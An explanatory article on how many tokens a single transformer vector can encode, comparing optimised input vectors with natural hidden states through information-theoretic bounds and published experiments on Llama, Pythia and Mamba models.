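# How much text a single transformer hidden-state vector can encode

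## What does it mean for one vector to encode a text?

Transformer language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, represent text as vectors, which are lists of a few thousand numbers. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found single vectors from which an unmodified model reproduces passages of up to 1,568 tokens (words or fragments of words). In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) instead started from a vector that a model produced while reading a 16-token passage, and recovered about half of the tokens.

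The two figures differ by a factor of about two hundred. They do not contradict each other, because the researchers tested different vectors for different things. Understanding the difference requires some background on what a transformer stores while it processes a text.

### The vectors inside a transformer

A model first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embedding of "froze" is the same in every sentence. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) notes that the vector entering the first layer carries no context.

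The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two corrections to it: one from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as a sum, here in lighter notation:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is what attention adds, and fₗ is what the feed-forward network adds. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. A hidden state, or residual-stream state, is the value of that sum at one token position after one layer. The model uses the state after the last layer to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary,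 then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer only adds to the hidden-state vector, but this can still erase information if the layer adds the negative of what is already there. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, writing out the negative of what they read in, which would free the space for something else. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, by contrast, describes information as preserved across depth.

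The models discussed here use causal attention, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at position t therefore depends only on the first t tokens, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains.

Suppose each word in the sentence "The harbour froze in March" is one token. Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. It would produce 5 embeddings and 5 × 34 = 170 hidden states for this sentence, not counting the vectors for the marker that models usually place at the start of a text. These 175 vectors contain 448,000 numbers in total.

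| Position | Embedding reflects | Hidden states can reflect | Next token to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The | harbour |
| 2 | harbour | The harbour | froze |
| 3 | froze | The harbour froze | in |
| 4 | in | The harbour froze in | March |
| 5 | March | The harbour froze in March | whatever follows |

Only the states at position 5 can reflect the whole sentence, so recovering the sentence from a single state requires one from that position. Predicting what follows "March" doesn't require a single state to encode the whole sentence, because attention draws on every position. At each layer, it compares a query computed at position 5 with a key computed at every position, converts the matches into weights, and uses them to sum the positions' value vectors. Models store the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache for reuse.

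The cache contains no information beyond what is in the hidden states. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that keys and values are fixed functions of those states, and they got identical output from six models after removing the cache and recomputing its contents. In their analysis, the next token depends on a layer's states at all positions up to the current one. Position 5 can therefore draw on "The harbour froze" from the states at positions 1 to 3. Training rewards good predictions, which a model can make without encoding the sentence in its last state.

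### Input vectors and mid-network states

An input vector is a vector that an experimenter feeds to the first layer where a token's embedding would normally go. Kuratov and colleagues put one in front of the text and adjusted its numbers by gradient descent, making many small changes, each in the direction that makes the desired text more probable. They kept the model's weights frozen.

An input vector at the first position has no earlier positions to attend to, so it alone determines every state, key and value at that position. For Gemma 3-4B, Qasim and colleagues count 5 kilobytes for one state and 136 kilobytes for one token's keys and values. A single input vector would therefore produce keys and values about 27 times its own size, spread over 34 layers and available to every position at which the model generates text. These keys and values add no information to the vector, but they let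 the frozen model use all of its layers to process it.

Within its own model, a hidden state taken after layer 10 passes only through the layers above it, which were trained to predict the next token. To recover the earlier text, a researcher has to give the state to a second model, the decoder. Zhao and colleagues did this by training an adapter, a small two-layer network that converts the state into one or more input vectors for the decoder. These vectors then pass through every layer of the decoder. The original state was not optimised for that decoder, whereas every number in the optimised input vector was set by gradient descent for the model that decodes it.

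### Counting tokens and bits

If a model gives the correct next token probability p, that token's cross-entropy is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. A text's total cross-entropy is the sum over its tokens. Suppose a model gives the five tokens of the example sentence the probabilities 1/16, 1/4096, 1/256, 1/4 and 1/32. The total is then 4 + 12 + 8 + 2 + 5 = 31 bits. If putting an input vector in front of the sentence raises all five probabilities to 1/2, the total falls to 5 bits, so the vector's information gain is 26 bits. Of that gain, 11 bits come from "harbour" and only 1 bit comes from "in", because the model already gave "in" a probability of 1/4.

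The number of tokens a model gets right depends on how it is tested. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. Given "The harbour", it has to rank "froze" first, even if it would have written something else after "The". In free-running decoding, the model continues from its own output, so if it starts with "The harbourmaster", everything after that builds on the mistake. Kuratov and colleagues score their passages by teacher forcing, whereas Zhao and colleagues score text that the decoder generated freely. The two figures at the head of this section therefore come from different tests as well as different vectors.

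### The translation bottleneck and the probing of sentence vectors

Researchers suspected that one vector was too small for a sentence even before the transformer was invented. In 2014 several groups built translation systems from two recurrent networks, a kind of network that reads or writes one word at a time and updates a state after each one. The first network, the encoder, reduced the source sentence to a fixed-length vector, and the second, the decoder, produced the translation from that vector. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, found that such systems did relatively well on short sentences but got worse quickly as sentences grew longer.

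Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that using a fixed-length vector limited translation performance. One of their test sentences concerns a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, "based on his status as a health care worker". The fixed-vector system translated the sentence correctly up to "a medical centre" but then departed from its meaning, ending with the French for "his state of health".

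Their remedy was attention. The encoder keeps a vector hⱼ for every source word, and for each word i of the translation the decoder forms a fresh mixture of them,

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

in which the weights αᵢⱼ sum to 1 and express how relevant source position j is at that step. For systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs to 100, rose from 17.82 to 26.75. The new system's scores also held up on sentences of 50 words or more, where those of the fixed-vector system had dropped steeply.

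It is less clear that the size of the vector was to blame. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, also encoded each sentence in a fixed-size vector and reported no difficulty with long sentences, though their vector had 8,000 numbers, compared with 1,000 units in Bahdanau's baseline. Feeding in the source sentence backwards helped most, raising BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6, above the 28.45 of Bahdanau's best attention model on the same test set. Reversing the words does not enlarge the vector, but Sutskever and colleagues say it makes training easier, which suggests that at least part of the bottleneck was in learning to use the vector.

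Attention still prevailed, and the 2017 transformer relies on it throughout. Researchers continued to study the older question in work on sentence embeddings, single vectors that represent whole sentences. Ray Mooney, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had quipped that you cannot cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector, with an expletive before "sentence" and another before "vector". Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) borrowed the line for the title of *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* and tested what such vectors keep.

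They used a method called probing, in which they froze a sentence encoder and trained a small classifier to answer a simple question about the sentence from its vector alone. They did this for ten questions, including the tense of the main verb and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. With one encoder trained on English-to-French translation, the classifier reached 89.5% accuracy on tense and 73.7% on swapped words, compared with 50% for guessing on both.

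Another encoder of the same design was trained to reproduce its own input. Using its vectors, the classifier placed sentences in the right length bracket 99.1% of the time but identified which of 1,000 candidate words a sentence contained only 17.5% of the time. When the same network had random weights instead, the classifier identified the word 88.8% of the time. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the trained encoder's vectors do contain the words, but in a form too complex for their classifier to read easily. If so, a low score reflects the classifier's limits as much as the vector's contents. A high score shows that the classifier can extract one property, but not whether anyone could recover the wording.

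### Four claims that share one verb

"This vector encodes that text" can mean at least four things. Here t is a text, D is a decoder, and h(t) is the natural hidden state at the last token of t, meaning the state an unmodified model produces when it processes t normally.

- Some vector v exists from which the decoder produces the text: D(v) = t.
- A trained compressor E can write such a vector for texts outside its training data: D(E(t)) = t.
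- The natural state differs for every text: h(t) ≠ h(t′) whenever t ≠ t′.
- A decoder can recover the text from the natural state: D(h(t)) = t, or nearly so.

If gradient descent finds a vector that encodes a particular text, as in the 1,568-token result, then such a vector exists. If it finds none, a better search might still succeed. The search starts with the text and can take any number of steps, so we learn little from it about what a network could encode in a single pass.

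Evidence about the compressor has to come from new texts. Researchers train the network once, fix its weights, and count how much of an unseen passage a decoder reproduces from its output. Kuratov and colleagues, surveying earlier work, put the best lossless rate of such systems at around ten tokens per vector, while their own search reached roughly 150 times that. When a compressor works on a text, its output also proves that a vector encoding that text exists. But the existence of such a vector doesn't mean a compressor can produce it, and the 150-fold gap shows how large the difference can be.

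Injectivity means that different texts yield different states. Because this is a mathematical property, the natural evidence for it is a proof, backed by a search for counterexamples. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about the map from a text to its sequence of states, and reports billions of comparisons on six models without a collision. Injectivity sets no minimum distance between states, so two states count as different even if they differ only in distant decimal places. A state can also determine its text without making the text easy to recover, just as an encrypted message determines its plain text but is hard to read without the key.

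The number of vectors available also matters. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* tries to recover a text from a matrix with one hidden state per position. With all the rows, a search can work from left to right and needs to identify only one new token per row. A search given only the last row has to find all the tokens at once.

Anyone who wants to read a model's internals needs to know how much text can be recovered from a single natural state. The evidence is a decoder's score on texts it did not train on. This score needs a control because the decoder is usually a language model itself and will write fluent, plausible sentences whatever vector it receives. When Zhao and colleagues paired states with unrelated texts to test how far fluency alone would go, performance collapsed, so the half of 16 tokens they recovered does come largely from the state. That result is a lower bound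 because a stronger decoder or a better-trained adapter could recover more, and no experiment of this type can show that the missing tokens are absent from the vector.

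## How much text could a vector of a given width hold in principle?

Decoding experiments give only lower bounds, so an upper limit has to come from counting the vector's possible values. A vector of fixed width and precision has a finite number of values, and a decoder that always picks its most probable token produces exactly one text from each, so it can't produce more distinct texts than there are values.

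### The counting bound

Let the vector have d numbers of b bits each, so that it can take at most 2^(d·b) different values. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|^L different texts of length L. For every one of these texts to have a vector of its own, there must be at least as many vectors as texts, so 2^(d·b) ≥ |V|^L. Taking logarithms gives the bound that Kuratov and colleagues use:

L ≤ d·b / log₂|V|

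Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so encoding one token takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits if all tokens are equally likely. The family's 1B model has vectors of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, each vector has 32,768 bits, which gives a limit of about 1,931 tokens. The 8B model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits, for a limit of about 3,862 tokens.

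The bound applies to all texts of a given length taken together. It implies that at least one text of 3,863 tokens has no vector that produces it, but some much longer texts can have one. For example, a vector that makes the model repeat "ha" forever produces an endless text.

### From 17 bits per token to three or four

Dividing by log₂|V| counts every token as about 17 bits, which is correct if all 128,256 tokens are equally likely at every step. In prose, some tokens are more likely than others. The five tokens of "The harbour froze in March" take 85 bits at 17 bits each, but 31 bits with the probabilities assumed for that sentence earlier.

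Arithmetic coding is a standard compression method that achieves this saving. The sender and receiver share a language model, and a text compresses to about as many bits as its total cross-entropy under that model. Using Pythia-160M, a small open model, Kuratov and colleagues shrank passages from old books by a factor of 6.8 on average, compared with 2.3 for the common compression program zlib. On random sequences of words, which are much less predictable, the factor with Pythia fell to 2.8.

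Larger models need fewer bits per token from a vector to reproduce a passage. When a vector lets a model reproduce a whole passage, the vector's information gain is close to the passage's total cross-entropy, so dividing the gain by the number of tokens gives a rough estimate of the bits needed per token. The results of Kuratov and colleagues on books work out at about 4.1 bits per token for Llama-3.2-1B and 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, required every token to be correct and measured an average gain of 4,391 bits over 1,438 tokens with the 8B model, again about 3.1 bits per token. These estimates are slightly low because a few bits of the passage's cross-entropy remain after the model has the vector.

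Replacing log₂|V| with 3 to 4 bits per token gives much higher limits of roughly 8,200 to 10,900 tokens for 2,048 numbers, and 16,400 to 21,800 for 4,096. These limits apply to typical prose; an unusual passage would need more bits per token. They also assume that the decoder matches vectors to texts as efficiently as possible, with no vector wasted, which a frozen language model was never trained to do.

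### Nominal bits and usable bits

Some of the 16 bits go unused because of the number format. Many language models use bfloat16, which uses eight bits for an exponent so that it can represent magnitudes from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸. If the numbers in a vector all have magnitudes between 1/256 and 1, they use only 8 different exponents. With 128 possible fractions and 2 signs, this leaves 8 × 128 × 2 = 2,048 usable patterns, or 11 bits per number.

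A larger loss occurs if the model cannot tell neighbouring vectors apart. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, build this into the count. They assume that all vectors lie within a radius r of the origin and that the model has a precision ε, meaning that it responds identically to all inputs inside the same small cube of side ε. With one input vector, it can then produce at most

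(1 + 2r/ε)^d

different texts, so each number is worth log₂(1 + 2r/ε) bits. If the model could distinguish 65,536 levels, each number would be worth 16 bits and the formula would reduce to the counting bound. With 16 levels, each number is worth 4 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers then has 16,384 usable bits, enough for about 966 arbitrary tokens or 4,100 to 5,500 tokens of prose. The even grid of cubes is a simplification, since floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero, and Meyer and colleagues discuss how to extend the argument to uneven spacing.

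Different vectors can also produce the same text. Kuratov and colleagues optimised vectors for 64-token passages several times from different random starting points. The vectors for one passage were often no more alike than vectors for different passages, even though each reproduced its passage perfectly. If every text had a thousand vectors, the capacity would fall by only about 10 bits. But the measured capacity of Llama-3.1-8B is about 4,900 bits, or 7% of the nominal 65,536. For duplication alone to explain the gap, each text would need about 2^60,000 vectors. Such a large count is conceivable because, if each of a vector's 4,096 numbers can vary even modestly without changing the text, the number of possible combinations is enormous.

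Measured in tokens, the same vectors seem to use more of their capacity. Kuratov and colleagues divide the number of extra tokens a vector lets the model predict by the counting bound. For this model, that is 1,094 out of 3,862, or 28%. The percentage is higher because the bound allots 17 bits to each token, while the model needs only about 3. However, they calculate that the vector takes up more disk space than the plain text of the 1,568 tokens it reproduces.

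### A vector with noise

The precision ε is a sharp cut-off: the model can distinguish two vectors or it can't. Information theory has a smoother version, due to Claude Shannon, in which random noise blurs every number. Let P be the average power (the mean square) of the part of each number that carries the text, and N the average power of the noise. The combined number typically spreads over a range proportional to √(P + N), while the noise blurs it by √N. That leaves about √((P + N)/N) distinguishable levels, or ½·log₂(1 + P/N) bits. For d independent numbers the capacity is

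C = (d/2) · log₂(1 + SNR)

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio P/N. For d = 4,096 and a ratio of 1, this gives 2,048 × log₂ 2 = 2,048 bits. For a ratio of 0.1 it gives 2,048 × log₂ 1.1, or about 280 bits.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits in 4,096 numbers | Tokens of prose, at 3 to 4 bits | Arbitrary tokens, at 17 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13,636 | 3,400–4,500 | 804 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 512–683 | 121 |
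| 0.1 | 282 | 70–94 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 7–10 | 2 |

The noise levels in the table are illustrative, not measured. By the same formula, the roughly 4,900 bits measured for an optimised vector would correspond to a ratio of about 4.

The formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every number, and independent of the text. It also assumes an ideal code that spreads the text over all d numbers and an optimal decoder. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, each number carries only half a bit, so the decoder has to combine many numbers to recover a single token.

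The noise in the formula stands for everything else in the state that a decoder cannot separate from the earlier wording. In a natural hidden state, this might include the model's developing prediction of the next token. A frozen model adds no random noise, because the same text gives the same hidden state every time, apart from rounding effects.

The assumption that all d numbers contribute equally also fails for real states. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier findings that much of the variance in transformer representations lies along a small number of directions. If the text signal were as strong as the noise in only 400 directions and absent from the rest, a vector of 4,096 numbers would have a capacity of 200 bits, enough for 50 to 67 tokens of prose.

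### Copying from a fixed memory

The same counting argument applies to any model that reads a text into a memory of fixed size and then has to repeat it. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) study models that update one state after each token, a class that includes the recurrent networks of early machine translation and newer designs such as Mamba. They place no limit on the model's parameters or computation and require only that its state belong to a finite set S, so the memory has log₂|S| bits.

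After the model has read a string, everything it writes depends on its state, so it can write at most |S| different strings. Suppose the input has L tokens, drawn at random from an alphabet of D tokens with equal probability. There are D^L possible inputs, and the model can copy at most |S| of them correctly, so its chance of success is at most

|S| / D^L

Jelassi and colleagues give the example of a state with 1,000 numbers at 32 bits and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The state has 32,000 bits and each token takes 15.6 bits, so the state can hold about 2,050 tokens. Beyond that length, the chance of a correct copy falls abruptly. It is below one in 40,000 for a string of 2,051 tokens, and each further token divides that upper bound by another 50,000.

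A transformer avoids the limit because it keeps keys and values for every position, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by lookup. Suppose it has to copy "The harbour froze in March" and has written as far as "froze in". It finds where those two words occur in the input, reads the word that follows them, and writes "March". Each position needs to store only its own word and enough about the preceding few to recognise the match. The method can fail if the sequence being matched occurs twice, but in random strings this quickly becomes unlikely as the sequence gets longer.

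The limit applies again when a researcher extracts one hidden state from the model and gives only that state to a decoder. The decoder then has d·b bits to work with, however large the cache was, and the argument about |S| applies with |S| = 2^(d·b). For random tokens, this gives the counting bound again. Prose takes only 3 or 4 bits per token if the decoder is a good language model.

Having enough room doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to use it. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. A 300-letter string contains about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 45 32-bit numbers. But the best fixed-state models needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn the task. The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, did not learn to copy 300-letter strings.

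### What theorems about prompts add

In prompt tuning, researchers also optimise a series of input vectors, called a soft prompt, to adapt a frozen model to a task. A vector optimised for a single text is a soft prompt of length one. Several groups have proved limits on what soft prompts can do, but most of the theorems concern tasks with many inputs, so they apply only indirectly to storing one text.

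In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) construct a transformer that, given the right prompt, can approximate any function whose output changes at a limited rate as its input changes, to a chosen accuracy. The construction rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite list of functions, and the prompt is an index into that list. The prompt therefore has to be long enough to give each function a different index. Because the transformer is built for this purpose, the result doesn't show that a pretrained model has the same ability.

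Wang and colleagues prove that no prompt, however long, can make a single-layer transformer with one attention head memorise certain pairs of examples. Both inputs in such a pair end in the same token. At that token, the prompt adds a contribution to the attention output that points in the same direction for both inputs, and the examples are chosen so that no single direction works for both. The proof requires full-rank attention matrices, target outputs that the feed-forward network can produce, and enough dimensions to choose suitable examples. They also show that some sets of n examples, with n smaller than d, need at least n prompt vectors in a single-layer model.

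Their result for deeper models has a stricter condition, which is that every attention block and every feed-forward block must shrink the distance between any two inputs. The transformer is then invertible, so no prompt can make it give the same output for two different inputs.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, drop most of these conditions. They point out that full rank is unrealistic for the value matrices, which in the language model BERT-base have rank 64 in a space of 768 dimensions. Their main theorem covers transformers of any depth, including those with causal attention. It assumes that all vectors lie within a radius r, that outputs only have to match their targets to within an error ε smaller than r/3, and that a change in the input changes the output by at most L times as much (here L is a rate, not a length). The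 number of output vectors a prompt can fix is then at most about

(number of prompt vectors) × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

Beyond that point, the share of possible outputs that any prompt can reach falls exponentially. For illustration, if r/ε = 300 and L = 1,000, the ratio of logarithms is about 3, so each prompt vector can determine about three output vectors.

The theorem's figure of three outputs per vector is compatible with 1,568 tokens per vector because an output takes far more bits to specify than a token. Specifying one output vector of 4,096 numbers to this accuracy takes about 27,000 bits, while specifying one token takes at most 17.

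The 2025 paper also proves a ceiling that holds for prompts of any length. Attention takes weighted averages over positions, so Meyer and colleagues treat a long prompt as a distribution of vectors and count how many distributions the model can tell apart. The ceiling grows roughly as (2Lr)^d. For a model with thousands of dimensions, it is astronomically high whenever 2Lr is clearly above 1, so it hardly constrains any prompt that people could use.

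The 2026 theorem, which counts texts, is the most relevant to a single vector. With m input vectors, at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(d·m) texts are reachable, so the longest length at which every text is reachable grows at most in proportion to m. Each further token multiplies the number of possible texts by |V| but leaves this limit unchanged. Past the critical length, the upper bound on the share of reachable texts therefore shrinks by a factor of |V| with every token, so performance should collapse abruptly. The count assumes a decoder that always takes the most probable token, but if such a decoder can't produce a text from any prompt, random sampling can't produce it with a probability above one half. In tests across architectures and model sizes, Meyer and colleagues found the bound accurate to within a factor of ten.

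The formula does not include the number of layers, so depth does not change the limit, but a deeper model can come closer to it. Tarasov and colleagues found that models cut down to their first few layers could reproduce less text from a vector.

Prompts made of real tokens are far more restricted than free vectors. One token from Llama 3's vocabulary can select among at most 128,256 outputs, which is about 17 bits, whereas a free vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has a nominal capacity of 65,536 bits. In a related result, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that if a frozen transformer cannot solve a long task without a prompt, then with high probability it also fails with a prompt much shorter than the task.

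Yu and colleagues also prove that, even for a single question and answer, deciding whether there is a token prompt of limited length that gives the desired result is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof concerns discrete tokens and specially constructed transformers. With a continuous vector, researchers can at least use the gradient to guide their search.

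## How many tokens can be packed into one vector optimised for a single text?

Kuratov and colleagues ran such a search from scratch for every passage they tested. The optimiser, the program that carries out the gradient descent, adjusts the vector m to lower the total cross-entropy of the passage's tokens t₁, …, t_N:

loss(m) = −Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | m, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The search ends when the model's top prediction at each position is the correct token, or after 5,000 steps. It took about a dozen seconds on one A100 GPU for a small model and a short passage, and 10 to 20 minutes for a larger model and a long passage.

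### Decoding capacity, token gain and information gain

The simplest of their measures is decoding capacity, the greatest length at which the model still gets more than 99% of the tokens right under teacher forcing:

L_max = max { L : accuracy(t₁, …, t_L | m) > 0.99 }

A token counts as correct if the model ranks it first. The threshold allows up to 15 errors in a passage of 1,568 tokens, but Tarasov and colleagues found that even a few errors can wreck free-running decoding.

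Decoding capacity includes tokens that the model would have predicted without any help. Token gain leaves them out:

C_tokens = (tokens right with m) − (tokens right without m)

Information gain makes the same comparison in bits, using the passage's total cross-entropy without the vector (H_LM) and with it (H_LM+m):

C_H = H_LM − H_LM+m

For "The harbour froze in March", suppose the model ranks only "in" first without a vector, but ranks all five tokens first with one. The token gain is 5 − 1 = 4, and the information gain is 26 bits, as worked out earlier. "Harbour" and "March" each add 1 to the token gain, but "harbour" adds 11 bits and "March" only 4, because "harbour" was much harder to predict without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues warn against comparing information gains between models with different vocabularies.

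### Books, fan fiction and random words

Kuratov and colleagues took their texts mainly from PG-19, a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg. They tested 50 passages at each of 16 lengths, from 64 to 3,072 tokens. Some models had probably seen these books in training, since Pythia's training data includes PG-19. They therefore also took passages from 21 fan-fiction stories that appeared online after October 2024, too late for the models' training. They made a third set by drawing words at random from a list of 100,000, so that knowing the language would not help a model.

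| Model | Decoding capacity, books | Decoding capacity, random words | Token gain, books | Information gain, books (bits) | Information gain, random words (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 71 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 158 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 512 | 288 | 349 | 1,600 | 2,062 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 426 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 720 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
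| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 1,094 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

Llama-3.1-8B passed the 99% test at 1,568 tokens but not at 2,048, the next of the 16 lengths tested, so its limit by this measure lies between the two. Likewise, the limit is between 512 and 768 tokens for the 1B model and between 1,024 and 1,280 for the 3B model. The limit also varies a lot between passages. Tarasov and colleagues lengthened each passage one token at a time and found that the 8B model averaged 1,438 tokens, with a standard deviation of 380.

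Familiarity with the books made little difference. All three Llama models had the same decoding capacity on fan fiction as on books, and the 8B model's token gain was 1,072 on fan fiction and 1,094 on books. Pythia-1.4B did slightly better on fan fiction (192 tokens) than on the books in its own training data (160 tokens).

On random words, the 8B model's decoding capacity fell by about half, to 792 tokens. That is still a lot of text for one vector, given how little of it the model can predict. Random words are slightly easier to encode than random tokens, because rare words break into several tokens and the later ones are easier to guess than the first. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that drawing tokens directly from the model's vocabulary might have given a somewhat lower figure.

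Decoding capacity is a rough measure for the weaker models. Mamba-130M had a decoding capacity of only 32 tokens on books but 84 on random words, though its token gain was nearly the same on both (66 and 63). Pythia-2.8B had a decoding capacity of 128 tokens but an average token gain of 150. Token gain can be higher than decoding capacity because a vector can add many correct tokens to a long passage without getting 99% of the tokens right.

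The effect does not depend on attention, since it also occurs in Mamba. Mamba cannot look back at the vector, so it has to keep the information in its fixed-size state through hundreds of updates. Mamba-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both reached 512 tokens, though Mamba's token gain was about a fifth lower.

### Exact reconstruction with memory tokens

Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, used nearly the same method. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, again on one passage at a time. Each passage ended with an end-of-text marker, so the model also had to stop in the right place. They counted a passage as a success only if the model reproduced it exactly within 3,000 training steps. Exact results are the same with or without teacher forcing, because a model that ranks every token first given the correct earlier ones will also reproduce the passage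 in free-running decoding.

The English passages came from a recent blog post about training language models, cut into pieces of 100 or 1,000 characters. The Spanish ones came from the website of an engineering faculty in Uruguay. The table shows how many passages out of 20 each model reproduced exactly.

| Model | English, about 23 tokens | English, about 213 tokens | Spanish, about 237 tokens |
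|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The 8B model's perfect score is expected, since these passages are far shorter than the ones Kuratov and colleagues packed into its vectors. The model needed an average of about 700 optimisation steps, or two minutes, for each of the longer English passages.

The failures of the smaller models are harder to reconcile with the other results. On the 213-token passages, Llama 3.2 1B got only 60% of tokens right, even under teacher forcing. Kuratov and colleagues got above 99% at 512 tokens with the same model, and Tarasov and colleagues averaged 402 tokens without an error. The choice of passages could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. It seems more likely that suitable vectors existed and the search did not find them. The learning rate (the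 optimiser's step size) for the smaller models was 20 to 100 times the one Kuratov and colleagues used, and most of the 1B model's searches on the longer English passages reached or came close to the 3,000-step limit.

### A limit in bits rather than tokens

The main finding of Kuratov and colleagues is that a passage's cross-entropy, rather than its length, decides whether it fits. They compared each passage's total cross-entropy before and after the search, and the results followed a simple pattern:

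H_LM+m ≈ max(0, H_LM − C)

C is roughly constant for each model. The model reproduces a passage that has fewer than C bits of cross-entropy. If the passage has more, the vector removes about C bits and leaves the rest.

For Llama-3.1-8B, C is about 4,900 bits. A 2,000-token passage at 2 bits per token has 4,000 bits, so it should fit. A 1,200-token passage at 5 bits per token is shorter but has 6,000 bits, so it should not fit. About 1,100 bits of uncertainty would remain, spread over its tokens.

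Random words are a good test of this idea because they have far more bits per token than prose. The 8B model's decoding capacity on random words was half that on books, but its information gain was only 7% lower. In the 1B and 3B models, information gain was slightly higher on random words than on books.

Tarasov and colleagues also tested SmolLM2-1.7B, another small open model, by letting it read up to 1,024 tokens of preceding text as ordinary input and using the vector to encode only the continuation. The preceding text hardly changed how much the vector could add. The vector encoded 353 to 364 tokens with preceding text and 335 without it, while its information gain was 1,154 to 1,255 bits with preceding text and 1,208 bits without it.

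The rule is less exact for other models. Kuratov and colleagues note that Pythia is an exception, and their figures show that Mamba and OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, are too. In these models, the information gain was 26% to 50% higher on random words than on books. Their token gain varied less. It was 158 on books and 144 on random words for Pythia-1.4B, and 132 and 129 for OPT-1.3B. For these models, a number of tokens could describe the limit almost as well.

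Two vectors that reproduce the same number of tokens can also differ in information gain, because the model only has to rank each correct token first, which it can do with a probability of 0.3 if every alternative has less. Tarasov and colleagues changed the loss by dividing the model's scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. A value below 1 exaggerates the differences between scores, so the loss on a token becomes small as soon as that token is slightly ahead of the alternatives. With T = 0.25, Pythia-1.4B reproduced 670 tokens, up from 421 with the ordinary loss, and Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,574, up from 1,424. At T = 0.1, the 8B model's information gain dropped to 2,141 bits, less than half its highest value. C therefore depends partly on the loss being optimised, and a vector that makes the model only just prefer each token can encode a long passage with fewer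 bits of information gain.

### The share of the capacity in use

Kuratov and colleagues define capacity utilisation as the token gain divided by the counting bound. For Llama-3.1-8B on books, it is 28%, while the information gain is only 7.4% of the vector's nominal bits. The first percentage is about 3.8 times the second because the bound is based on 17 bits per token, whereas the vector supplies about 4.4 bits (4,866 / 1,094) for each extra token the model predicts correctly.

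On random words, the 8B model's utilisation falls to 623 / 3,862 ≈ 16% in tokens, but it falls less in bits, to 6.9%. The share in bits is therefore the better guide to how much of the vector the model uses, while the share in tokens depends more on how predictable the text is.

Kuratov and colleagues report that the 8B model uses its vector much more fully than the 3B model, which they list with the same width of 4,096 numbers. Sastre and Rosá, however, list the 3B model at 3,072. With that width, its utilisation rises from 19% to 25% in tokens and from 5.0% to 6.7% in bits, and most of the difference disappears. The information gain per number in the vector is then similar throughout the family:

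| Model | Numbers in the vector | Information gain, books (bits) | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 2,120 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 3,292 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4,866 | 1.19 |

Each number in the vector is stored in 16 bits, but these searches use only a little more than one of them. Much of the larger models' advantage in this family would then come from wider vectors, and less of it from using the vectors better.

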